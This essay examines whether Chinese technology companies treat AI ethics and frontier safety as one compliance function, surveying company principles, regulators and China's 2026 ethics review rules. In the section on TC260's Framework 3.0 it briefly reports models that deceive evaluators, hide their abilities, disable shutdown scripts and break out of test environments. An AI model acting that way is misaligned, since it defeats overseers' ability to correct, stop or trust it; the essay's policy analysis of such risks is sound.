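# AI ethics committees and safety commitments of Chinese technology companies

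## The companies, the regulators and the question

Chinese technology companies make public promises about artificial intelligence (AI) under the headings of ethics and safety. Since about 2018, they have published ethical principles on matters such as fairness and privacy, run "tech for good" programmes (the slogan is Tencent's) and set up ethics committees, which are internal bodies that set ethical rules for a company's technology or review projects against them. Since 2024, many of the same companies have signed safety pledges about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Frontier safety means preventing severe harm from such models, which could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or could become impossible for people to control.

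The question is whether Chinese technology companies treat ethics and frontier safety as one compliance function, meaning that the same people, procedure, risk list and regulator cover both. A company that already has an ethics committee could make it responsible for frontier risks too. It could also keep the two separate, with a compliance office handling ethics and engineers, or nobody, handling frontier safety. The difference matters because Chinese law now requires companies to review AI projects on ethical grounds, while the frontier safety pledges are voluntary. If one function covers both, the legal duty may make companies more likely to keep their voluntary pledges.

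### The companies

Internet and computer-vision firms published the first ethics documents. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat, Baidu a search engine, and Alibaba online shops and a cloud business; its affiliate Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. SenseTime and Megvii became known for facial recognition. All of these companies had products that raised ethical problems well before chatbots did. In March 2019 the chief executives of Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals for AI ethics rules at China's annual political meetings, according to Danit Gal's essay for the British foundation Nesta. Tencent had published its principles the year before. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, rated Tencent's principles the most detailed that any Chinese company had produced by then.

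A younger set of firms emerged with the rise of large language models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, develops the GLM models in Beijing. Moonshot makes Kimi, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI also make their own models. ByteDance belongs with them because it develops the chatbot Doubao, but it also owns TikTok and is as much an internet company as Tencent. Some leaders of the younger firms discussed frontier risk early. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

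The two sets overlap, since Alibaba also builds the Qwen models and Tencent the Hunyuan models. China Daily, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, named both alongside DeepSeek and Moonshot as makers of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) that had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. Alibaba and Tencent could extend their older ethics programmes to cover a frontier model, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI, all founded in 2023, had no such programmes to extend.

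### Who oversees them

No single agency governs AI in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the police and the foreign ministry among the bodies involved.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and the country's main online censor. It has the most direct control over chatbots because developers must register a service with it, a process called filing, before offering the service to the public. According to Concordia AI, the developer tests the model against a bank of questions, officials get access to it before launch, and both the provincial and national authorities must approve it. The questions deal mostly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. *Chinese AISI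 Counterparts*, a 2024 report on state-linked Chinese institutions that do AI safety work, concluded that if anyone in China were to block a model over safety, it would probably be the CAC.

The CAC also guides work on the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary catalogue of risks and countermeasures written by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Companies also contribute to the framework, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of the second version.

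The lead on AI ethics has passed from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose main job is to develop the industry. MOST backed the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, and a month later its expert committee issued the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI. Executives of Megvii and the online retailer JD.com sat on that committee, MERICS noted, so the companies were helping to write the principles that would apply to them. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued the rules requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). In July MIIT guided an action plan on AI ethics for other countries to take up, as Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports.

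Two more bodies act as intermediaries between the state and the companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that writes policy reports, helps draft standards and tests models, including for safety. It plans standards to support the 2026 ethics rules and has said that it may open a centre to carry out ethics reviews for others. It also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies and universities that launched an industry pledge on ethics in 2019 and one on safety in 2024. If any Chinese body brings together work on ethics and frontier safety, it is most likely to be CAICT.

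### Two words: anquan and lunli

Some of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the absence of accidental harm, and "security", protection from attack or threat. For example, the pledge that 17 companies signed through the AIIA in December 2024 is usually called the Artificial Intelligence *Safety* Commitments in English, but Concordia AI uses both words to translate *anquan* in one of the pledge's headings, a promise to advance "frontier safety and security research".

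In official use, *anquan* has a broader meaning still. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who argues that the Party's call for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI has historically meant national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of the systems. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, observes that a substantial part of the CAC's model tests checks for agreement with the Party's own idea of safety. A company that reports heavy spending on *anquan* may therefore be referring to political content filters, data protection or research on dangerous capabilities.

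*Lunli* (伦理) means ethics, and in the phrase "science and technology ethics" it names a field of regulation with its own review procedure. The AIIA's 2019 Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline is an early example of linking ethics to review. Companies took part in the consultation over it, and Article 10 called on them to "integrate ethical principles into all aspects of AI-related activities" and to carry out ethical reviews. Gal thought the article unusual at the time, among both Chinese and foreign principles, because it included a procedure as well as values.

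The terms *lunli* (ethics) and *anquan* (safety or security) overlap. In April 2024, the AIIA and CAICT launched their AI Safety Benchmark, a set of test questions for models. They treated *lunli* as a branch of *anquan* by making science and technology ethics one of the benchmark's three parts, alongside data security and content security.

### Which harms belong where

To compare companies, this section treats bias, invasion of privacy and manipulation of users as ethics concerns, and loss of human control and help with weapons or cyberattacks as frontier safety concerns. Official examples mostly fit this division. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the ethical risks that made MIIT's new review scheme necessary. On frontier safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in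 Beijing in March 2024 set red lines against autonomous replication, power seeking, weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control under "ethical risks", alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. It describes uncontrollable AI as systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. Cyberattacks and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are listed under "cyberspace risks" and "real-world risks". A company could therefore assign runaway AI to its ethics committee and AI assistance with weapons to its security team, and follow the official text in both cases.

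The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), instead sorts risks by origin: flaws in the technology, misuse or failure in its application, and knock-on effects on society. The last class includes both damage to ethical norms and escape from human control. The technical flaws include algorithmic bias as well as models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. The framework cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The state's catalogue thus covers ethics and frontier safety together without treating them as separate subjects, but it doesn't show whether companies do the same in practice.

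### Four tests of one compliance function

On personnel, the result is positive if a company names one committee or executive in charge of both bias reviews and tests for dangerous capabilities. It is negative if the company has an ethics committee and a frontier safety team with different members and different bosses. Titles are poor evidence because a unit can sound like a merger of the two fields without doing the work of either. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (August 2026) described a new top-level unit under Wang Yinglei, who had overseen platform responsibility at TikTok. The unit's reported work is sourcing, generating, cleaning and grading data for ByteDance's models, and the description doesn't mention ethics review or testing models for weapons capabilities.

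On procedure, a positive result would be a single review that covers both discrimination and dangers such as help with making a virus, with the same reviewers able to stop the project on either ground. The result would be negative if separate reviews handled these issues without sharing their findings. Separate reviews are quite likely because of timing. The 2026 rules place ethics review before a project goes ahead, when there may be no trained model to examine, but nobody can measure how much a model could help with making a virus until the model exists.

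A company passes the **risk list** test if its own working list includes both kinds of harm, with a check or threshold for each. It fails if its ethics code stops at fairness, privacy and transparency and the severe risks appear only in a safety framework. A safety framework is a published document that states which severe risks the company tests for, which thresholds it will not cross and what it does when it nears them. The word "controllable" already appeared in Tencent's 2018 principles, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists controllability as one focus of the new ethics reviews, but the term is ambiguous. It can mean that a user may switch off a recommendation feed, or that a laboratory can shut down a model that resists. Only the second meaning concerns frontier safety, so the word alone should not count as a pass.

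**Regulator.** The result would be positive if one agency received reports on both subjects and could act on either. It would be negative if ethics went to MIIT, chatbot launches to the CAC, and the frontier pledge to the AIIA, which is an industry association, not a regulator. The formal arrangement is closer to the negative result, but the agencies' roles overlap a lot. The Party's central cyberspace office, which is the CAC under another name, helped write the draft of MIIT's ethics rules, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued a separate regulation on AI companions, so emotional dependence, an ethical risk in MIIT's field, is also the CAC's responsibility.

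These tests should not carry equal weight. A government can settle the last one by decree, and a company can quickly pass the third by copying TC260's headings into a policy document. Shared people and a shared procedure are much better evidence of what a company does, because they cost money and change who can stop a launch. Where a company has published nothing, the result is unknown rather than negative.

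### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- **2018:** Tencent publishes its AI principles.
- **May–June 2019:** The Beijing AI Principles, the draft Joint Pledge and MOST's Governance Principles appear within weeks of one another.
- **2022:** The central authorities issue Opinions on science and technology ethics, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) treats as the top-level design for what followed.
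- **2023:** Trial measures on ethics review cover science and technology in general. In July, interim measures on generative AI bring in filing for public chatbots.
- **May 2024:** Zhipu signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, along with 15 other companies from around the world.
- **September 2024:** TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **December 2024:** The AIIA announces that 17 Chinese companies have signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.
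- **July 2025:** A slightly expanded version of those commitments comes out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes DeepSeek's absence from this round.
- **March–April 2026:** MIIT and nine other bodies adopt the AI ethics review measures on 20 March, by the date in Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and make them public in early April.
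- **September 2026:** TC260 releases version 3.0 of the Framework.

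## Company ethics principles and "tech for good" programmes

Tencent and Baidu proposed their first AI principles in 2018, when neither had a frontier model. Tencent's principles connected ethics and safety most clearly, because they covered both biased data and future superintelligence. The slogan "tech for good" is a much poorer guide than these principles to how a company handles either subject, since at Tencent it now refers mostly to philanthropy.

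### Tencent's "tech for good"

Accounts of the origin of Tencent's slogan "tech for good" differ by about a year. *Tech for Good*, by the company's in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, dates the programme from 2017 and defines the phrase as using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose". According to KrASIA's *Tencent celebrates 21st anniversary with new corporate philosophy*, Tony Zhang, a co-founder and former chief technology officer, first unveiled the slogan in early 2018, but it got little attention until Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, took it up on WeChat the next year. Pandaily's *Tencent’s Pony Ma Declares Company’s New Mission And Vision Statement* treated Ma's post as the point at which Tencent adopted the slogan. Tencent formally adopted it on 11 November 2019, when it announced its new mission and vision in *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019).

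At first the programme consisted mainly of research and persuasion. The institute ran surveys and an annual forum, gave an award and collected case studies. It defined "tech for good" as both spreading the benefits of new technology and making sure that Tencent's own products did not misuse it.

In Tencent's 2019 statement, "tech for good" mostly concerned video games. The company said that it had added its system for limiting excessive play by minors to all its games that year, and that it would close any game that failed to adopt the system. Outsiders could check that promise, and keeping it could cost Tencent revenue. But KrASIA noted that the government was already tightening its control of mobile gaming, so the promise wasn't entirely voluntary.

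Tencent (2021) announced on 19 April 2021 that it would invest an initial RMB50 billion (about $7.7 billion) in "sustainable innovations for social value". It merged its charitable foundation and its corporate responsibility work into a new Sustainable Social Value Organisation under Caitlyn Chen, who had run Tencent News. The fields it named for funding included basic science, education, rural development, carbon neutrality and technology for older people, but not AI ethics or AI safety.

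Four months later, on 18 August, Tencent pledged another RMB50 billion for "common prosperity", bringing the total to RMB100 billion, according to TechNode's *Tencent pledges another $7.7 billion to fight social problems in China* (2021). Yicai Global's *Tencent to Donate USD7.7 Billion to Promote China’s ‘Common Prosperity’* noted that President Xi Jinping had stressed common prosperity at a Party meeting the day before.

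Tencent has spent the money slowly. By the end of 2025 it had spent RMB15.7 billion on these initiatives, according to its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026). If that figure covers both pledges, it is about 16% of the promised total after more than four years. Tencent set no deadline in its April 2021 announcement, so it is not late, but the promised total is a poor guide to the size of the programme.

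The projects are real and often useful. In *Pony Ma*, an article extract on Tencent's website, Ma (2023) traced one of them to an employee who collapsed and died on a morning jog. Tencent built an emergency system that calls nearby volunteers and shows people where to find a defibrillator. Tencent reports that by the end of 2025 the system had connected more than 27,000 defibrillators and supported over 57,000 rescues, including more than 2,100 cases of cardiac arrest. Tencent also sends earthquake warnings to phones, supports basic research through a foundation it endowed with RMB10 billion, and has adapted the noise reduction from its video-meeting software for cochlear implants.

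Tencent's "tech for good" programme uses AI as a tool, for example to piece together more than 4,000 fragments of stone tablets from the Xixia imperial tombs. It does not examine how Tencent's own models might go wrong. In its 2025 report, Tencent puts responsible AI under product governance, with a committee of technical managers in the lead, while the social value unit runs the charitable projects. Ma argued in 2023 that social value should not be left to a separate department, but the unit responsible for it is still separate from AI oversight. Spending on "tech for good" should therefore not count as evidence of either ethics review or frontier safety work.

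### Tencent's AI principles

An essay for the World Economic Forum (2019) dates Tencent's AI principles to late 2018, when Ma proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, dean of Tencent Research Institute, gave the four principles the English acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared them to Noah's Ark.

The principles seem to have started as speeches. After the release of the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, TechNode listed a talk Si gave on 3 December 2018 and said that neither Tencent nor Baidu had published its principles. It still judged Tencent's to be the most comprehensive public discussion of the subject from China.

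A fuller version from Tencent Research Institute explains what each word covers:

- **Available** includes fairness. Developers should use accurate, representative and unbiased data, and the institute suggests audits, impact assessments and an "ethical board" as ways of dealing with discrimination.
- **Reliable** covers testing, privacy and defence against cyberattacks. It also covers "digital security, physical security, and political security", which shows how much the idea of *anquan* can take in.
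- **Comprehensible** means that people should get explanations of decisions that AI makes or assists, and relief if it harms them.
- **Controllable** requires effective human control and a limit on where AI may be applied. Under a "precautionary principle", it also asks developers to ensure that any future artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence "serves the interests of humanity". AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence one that far exceeds them.

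So at least one early company text did cover both ethics and frontier safety, about six years before the AIIA's safety commitments. The institute named procedures that a company could set up for bias. Its treatment of superintelligence, however, falls short of the risk list test because it stated only the desired outcome, with no test that a model must pass and nobody responsible for stopping it.

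Tencent has since replaced these principles with five Responsible AI Principles, which it says it "formalised" in 2025. The new principles, published on its website, commit the company to AI that serves humanity, to managing risks, to setting "safety red lines", to telling users about AI's limits and to working with the rest of the industry. The risks it names concern privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and misuse.

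The five principles no longer mention AGI, superintelligence or human control. They add red lines that could cover the same subjects, but don't specify what those lines are, so it is unclear whether they rule out help with a biological weapon or only illegal content.

Tencent has also reversed the relationship between ethics and safety. In 2018 Si called the scheme an "ethical ark" and made safety one part of it. Tencent now treats fairness and privacy as ways to strengthen its "AI safety capabilities". Its ESG report for 2024 had already combined the two, promising AI that is "safe, ethical and responsibly governed" in the same passage that mentioned signing the AIIA's safety pledge. Tencent evidently finds it natural to present ethics and safety to investors as one subject. However, control of a very capable model, which would be the hardest part of safety to handle through an ordinary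 ethics programme, was more explicit in 2018 than it is now.

### Baidu, Megvii and SenseTime

Baidu's AI principles followed public anger over its chief executive's comments on privacy. On 26 March 2018, Robin Li told a forum in Beijing that Chinese consumers were often willing to let companies use some of their data in exchange for convenience. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) records that Li added the condition "under the premise of privacy protection", but this did little to calm the anger online. On 26 May, Li discussed AI principles at a government data conference in Guizhou. The timing suggests, but does not prove, an attempt to repair the damage.

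Baidu has four AI ethics principles. AI should be safe and controllable, which Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, calls the highest principle. It should also give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow, and bring them more freedom and possibilities. The investment manager Federated Hermes found these principles in Baidu's 2020 ESG report, and Li repeated them in the 2022 report, according to MarTech Series' *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*.

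Privacy is not on the list, which is odd given what had just happened. Li said it falls under the first principle. According to the translation in China Media Project's *Robin Li on AI and the Private Sector* (2018), when the Beijing News asked how companies could protect user data, Li answered that the highest principle of AI is security, and that this meant more than avoiding harm to customers' lives and property. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Baidu could make one promise that covered both car crashes and personal data.

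Cars were probably the more important of the two to Baidu's engineers. In October 2018, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an international group that works on responsible AI. The Partnership cited Baidu's self-driving platform Apollo, on which Baidu had published a safety report that July, as evidence of Baidu's commitment. In this setting, "controllable" suggests a vehicle that behaves predictably on the road, and is probably not an early promise about models that escape human control.

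Li and Ma's proposals to the political meetings of March 2019 named self-driving vehicles, gene editing and data privacy as areas that needed rules, according to South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*. Baidu's proposal emphasised sharing China's own wisdom with AI ethicists abroad, while Tencent's emphasised how society would use AI, according to Nesta. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reports that Li told a plenary meeting on 10 March that the government should lead the design of ethical norms and research into them.

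Megvii, which sold facial recognition, published its principles later in 2019. Arcesati's MERICS study *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (2021) gives their title as "Core Principles of our AI Practice". They cover human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, accountability and fairness. Megvii also set up an ethics committee to oversee them.

Megvii co-founder Yin Qi sat on the seven-member national expert committee. The committee's Governance Principles have eight headings, including fairness, privacy, and "safety and controllability". DigiChina's *Translation* of the text also includes a promise to keep researching "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Yin therefore helped write a broader list of risks for the country than the one Megvii adopted.

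SenseTime, Megvii's main rival, states three principles: sustainable development, a human-centred approach and controllable technology. It calls its approach to governance "balanced", meaning that ethical limits should accompany the industry's growth. The sustainable development principle has more to do with social and environmental development than with catastrophic risks.

### The principles side by side

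The table compares the topics each company named in its main statements. Headings can leave out much of the detail, so a topic's absence from a heading is weaker evidence that the company did not address it than its absence from a full text such as Tencent's.

| Principles | Fairness | Privacy | Controllability | Long-term or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2018 | As equal access to technology | Not listed; Li includes it in security | Yes, in the highest principle | No |
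| Tencent (ARCC), 2018 | Yes, with suggested procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes, AGI and superintelligence |
| Megvii, 2019 | Yes | Yes | As human oversight | No separate heading |
| SenseTime | No separate heading | No separate heading | Yes | No separate heading |
| Tencent (Responsible AI), 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named; unspecified "red lines" |

Controllability is the most common item, but only Tencent's 2018 text extends it to superintelligence.

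The Beijing AI Principles similarly encourage "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the principles, according to TechNode. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led the project, and its founding members included Baidu, ByteDance and Megvii, according to MERICS. The academy's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) dates the release to 25 May 2019, three days earlier than TechNode does.

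By mid-2019, Chinese companies were therefore familiar with long-term risk and willing to discuss it as part of ethics. A company that now claims frontier safety is too new or too foreign for its ethics programme would have to explain its own earlier endorsement.

The companies gave up nothing by endorsing these principles. A published principle can show that a company knew about a problem by a certain date and how it chose to describe it. It also gives journalists, investors and regulators something to hold the company to, and comparing versions can reveal what the company has dropped. But it can't show that anyone changed a product because of it. That would take a record of a decision, such as a launch that reviewers delayed or a contract that the company refused, and none of these principles comes with one. In 2019 TechNode similarly criticised Si's speech as too short on detail to persuade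 a reasonable sceptic.

### Why the companies published

Public anger was one reason for Baidu and other companies that handled facial images and personal data to publish reassuring principles. In a 2019 survey cited by MERICS, more than 70% of respondents were worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. That August, users turned against ZAO, an app that put their faces into film clips, and regulators ordered its owner to make changes.

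Investors were another audience for these commitments. The MERICS account of how Megvii's ethics committee was supposed to work relies on the company's 2019 application to list its shares in Hong Kong. As a facial recognition company seeking foreign investment, Megvii had to explain how it would avoid scandal. Federated Hermes discussed Baidu's programmes for training workers in AI with the company and asked it to include examples in future reports. Tencent publishes its principles in an annual ESG report that follows the Hong Kong exchange's reporting code, and it opens the report with news of a better rating from MSCI, which grades companies for investors. Investors mostly want to know that a policy exists, which explains why the promises are so general but does not mean they are false.

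The third reason was government policy. In its 2017 AI development plan, the government called for an ethical framework and codes of conduct, with a first set of laws and norms due by 2025. Companies that wrote principles early could influence the official version, as Megvii did through its committee seat.

Tencent's philanthropy followed state priorities even more closely. Ma presented the areas for the first RMB50 billion as priorities under China's "new development pattern", and the second pledge took its name from Xi's slogan. Josh Ye reported in the South China Morning Post that Ma was promoting Tencent's social value as scrutiny of its possible monopoly power in games and social media grew. That scrutiny gave Tencent an obvious interest in showing that it was useful to the government.

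MERICS argues that these incentives conflict with the principles. The government supports AI companies with favourable policies and is often a major customer. Its security agencies want facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities, so a company that refuses to supply them loses business and political goodwill. The Party ranks stability above individual privacy, so officials see no contradiction between ethical principles for the public and surveillance of people they consider a threat. Companies have little power to resist, and many, according to MERICS, don't seem troubled by the work. Proper safeguards are also expensive and slow down development.

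I find no reason to doubt this as an account of surveillance, but only part of it carries over to frontier safety.

The state buys surveillance technology, but it does not want a model to escape human control, and TC260's framework lists this among the risks to prevent. On this point, the government's interest supports what Tencent wrote in 2018. The commercial pressure remains, because tests for dangerous capabilities cost money and can delay a launch even if officials approve of the tests.

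Some of the companies did serious work before anyone required it, which is the best argument in their favour. In 2017 three Tencent units, including its AI laboratory, wrote a book with CAICT that MERICS says contained one of China's earliest detailed discussions of AI safety. Baidu's security researchers studied attacks that could fool the AI in self-driving cars. WeChat restricted access to ZAO during the scandal, citing security risks. Li and Ma also asked the government for rules that would bind their own companies. MERICS accepts that the companies' research and principles represent good intentions.

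The technical research is the most persuasive part of this case because it required money and skilled people. The requests for rules are more ambiguous, since large companies can often shape the rules they ask for and can afford to comply with them. But the research mostly concerned products that Baidu and Tencent already sold or hoped to sell, where a failure would hurt the company directly. Tencent may have been able to write freely about superintelligence in 2018 because it was not such a product.

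## What Chinese law requires of company ethics review

None of those early principles bound the companies that published them. Since December 2023, however, Chinese law has required any company whose AI research touches sensitive ethical areas to run an ethics committee, and since March 2026 that committee has had a detailed procedure to follow. The procedure directly addresses bias and privacy. It covers loss of control only through a loosely worded "controllability" criterion, and it does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

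### From a Party document to a legal duty

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. The Opinions set policy for all fields of science and left ministries to write the detailed rules. Some provisions took years to carry out. The national society for science and technology ethics that the Opinions called for did not open until 27 November 2026, at Fudan University in Shanghai, Xinhua reported (温 and 樊, 2026, *新华鲜报丨推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*).

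In September 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies adopted general measures on ethics review that apply to companies. The measures took effect on 1 December. Article 4 requires organisations working in fields such as medicine or AI to set up an ethics review committee if their "research involves sensitive S&T ethics areas". Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The quotation is from *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

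The 2023 Measures don't define "sensitive", but their list of high-risk activities strongly suggests what the term covers. Three of the seven entries concern computing, including one on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Even in 2023, a company with a popular news feed or chatbot would have struggled to argue that the duty did not apply to it.

MIIT published a draft of separate rules for AI on 7 August 2025. The draft was less strict about committees, requiring them only of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", a phrase that a company short of experts might have used as an excuse not to set one up. The final rules, the 2026 Measures, drop the phrase. Article 9 makes each organisation responsible for its own reviews and requires it to set up an AI ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. The Chinese text of the 2026 Measures appears in *清风物语* (2026),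 a newsletter from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院).

Under that cross-reference, it seems that every AI project with ethical risks needs a review, but only companies doing sensitive work need a committee of their own. Article 4 of the 2023 Measures limits the committee requirement to sensitive research, and Article 12 of the 2026 Measures requires companies without a committee to send their projects to an outside centre. Geopolitechs describes the duty more broadly, as compulsory for all companies engaged in AI development. The difference hardly matters for Tencent, Alibaba or DeepSeek, since a popular chatbot almost certainly counts as sensitive.

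The 2026 Measures took effect on 20 March, the day the ten departments adopted them and about two weeks before MIIT announced them. They contain no transitional rule for projects already under way.

### The review, step by step

Whether a review takes place depends first on the company's own judgement. The 2026 Measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The leader of such a project must apply to the company's committee for review. A leader who sees no such risk has no reason to apply, and the Measures do not assign anyone outside the company to check that judgement in advance.

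The 2023 Measures still govern most of the committee's make-up. The committee needs at least seven members, including people of different genders and people from other organisations. Members serve terms of up to five years and may serve again. The 2026 Measures add that the members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The company has to protect the committee's independence, but it also has to provide the committee's staff, offices and money, and neither set of Measures requires outsiders to hold a majority.

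The project leader's application has three main parts. A plan sets out the project's aims, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users. A risk assessment covers the ethical risks of the expected uses, how the team will monitor and prevent them, and what it will do in an emergency. Finally, the leader signs a promise to follow the rules on AI ethics and research integrity.

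If the committee accepts the file, it chooses one of three routes:

- The general route requires a meeting of the committee.
- The simplified route needs only two members. It is for projects no riskier than everyday life, small changes to approved projects, and follow-up reviews where little has changed. If either member objects or the two disagree, the project moves to the general route.
- The emergency route, for events such as a public health crisis, should generally take no more than 72 hours.

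On the general route, at least five members must attend, including people from the different professional backgrounds. Outside advisers can give opinions but can't vote. The 2026 Measures set no voting threshold, so the 2023 rule applies, which requires support from at least two thirds of the members present. With five members present, a project needs four votes for approval.

Article 15 gives the committee six subjects to examine:

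- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that drives workers too hard.
- Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system holds up in extreme conditions, whether users can control and interrupt its basic operations, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
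- Transparency: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, workings and potential risks, and uses technical methods to make it easier to explain.
- Accountability: whether logs record enough to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects personal data throughout collection, storage and use.

The 2025 draft had no separate heading for privacy. Adding one brings the official list closer to the principles that Tencent and Megvii published years earlier.

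The committee has 30 calendar days from acceptance to decide, though it can extend the deadline for complex cases. It can approve the project, reject it, or require changes and review it again. The English version from Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", which would let a company proceed without a second review, but the Chinese text reprinted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences requires one. The Chinese wording also leaves room for other kinds of decision, so the committee may still be able to give the conditional approval that the 2023 Measures allow.

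An applicant who disagrees with the committee's decision has three working days to appeal. The appeal goes to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. Neither set of Measures provides for an appeal to anyone outside the committee.

After approving a project, the committee must generally review it again within 12 months, or within six months if the project is on the official high-risk list. Project leaders must also report changes in risk promptly, and the committee can suspend or stop the work. These later reviews matter for frontier safety because by then there may be a trained model to test.

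A company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre, which a provincial authority or national ministry sets up with an existing organisation. The centre needs full-time qualified staff and may also offer training and advice. It can't both review a project and carry out the government's second review of it. This ban, which the 2025 draft lacked, removes a conflict of interest.

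### The high-risk list and Article 26

Three kinds of AI project need expert re-examination after the committee has given its preliminary approval:

1. systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
2. algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

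These are the three computing entries from the 2023 list, almost unchanged. A private company applies to the provincial authority, while a company owned by the central government applies to the relevant ministry. Under the 2023 rules, the authority assembles a panel of at least five respected specialists, along with experts in fields such as ethics and law. Members of the company's committee cannot serve on the panel. The panel can only approve or disapprove, by a two-thirds vote of all its members, and must generally reply within 30 days.

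The panel examines the committee's opinion and whether the committee assessed the risks properly. The panel's instructions don't require it to run its own tests on a model. It must also consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which could help a company if the panel thinks the project is important to the country.

Article 26 allows a company to skip this panel if the state already controls the activity through registration, filing or a licence, and that control includes an ethics check. The article names generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, the official term for AI-generated media such as deepfakes. MIIT (工业和信息化部) explained in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the article reduces the burden on companies.

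The 2023 Measures already had a similar waiver, but they named only administrative approval as a kind of control. Article 26 also names registration and filing, which makes the waiver much easier for an internet company to use.

In this example, a private company plans a public chatbot able to influence opinion. The company applies to the panel on the day its committee gives preliminary approval, the committee and the panel each use their full 30 days, and nobody asks for changes.

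| Step | Without Article 26 | With Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the file | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Committee completes its own review | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Expert panel replies | Day 60 | Not needed |
| Earliest final approval | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Deadline to register the project | Day 90 | Day 60 |
| Latest usual date for the first follow-up | About day 240 | About day 210 |

Article 26 shortens the procedure by 30 days and exempts the company from the only outside review, but the company's own committee must still review the project. The chatbot also seems to remain on the high-risk list, so both columns of the table include the duty to register it and the six-month follow-up. If the committee had rejected the project on day 30, an appeal that used all the time allowed would have led to a new decision around day 44.

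The company must still complete the filing before launch, and the Measures set no timetable for that. The panel would review the project before the company builds it, but the filing comes when the chatbot is nearly ready for the public. A company that relies on Article 26 can therefore start work with only its own committee's approval, expecting the CAC, the internet regulator, to check the product later.

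Article 26 could exempt most public chatbots from the panel's review. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes the rules for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, which both require providers to file an algorithm if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise society. The second entry on the high-risk list uses almost the same description. The same feature therefore usually sends a product to the panel and makes it subject to filing, and the filing may then exempt it from the panel's review.

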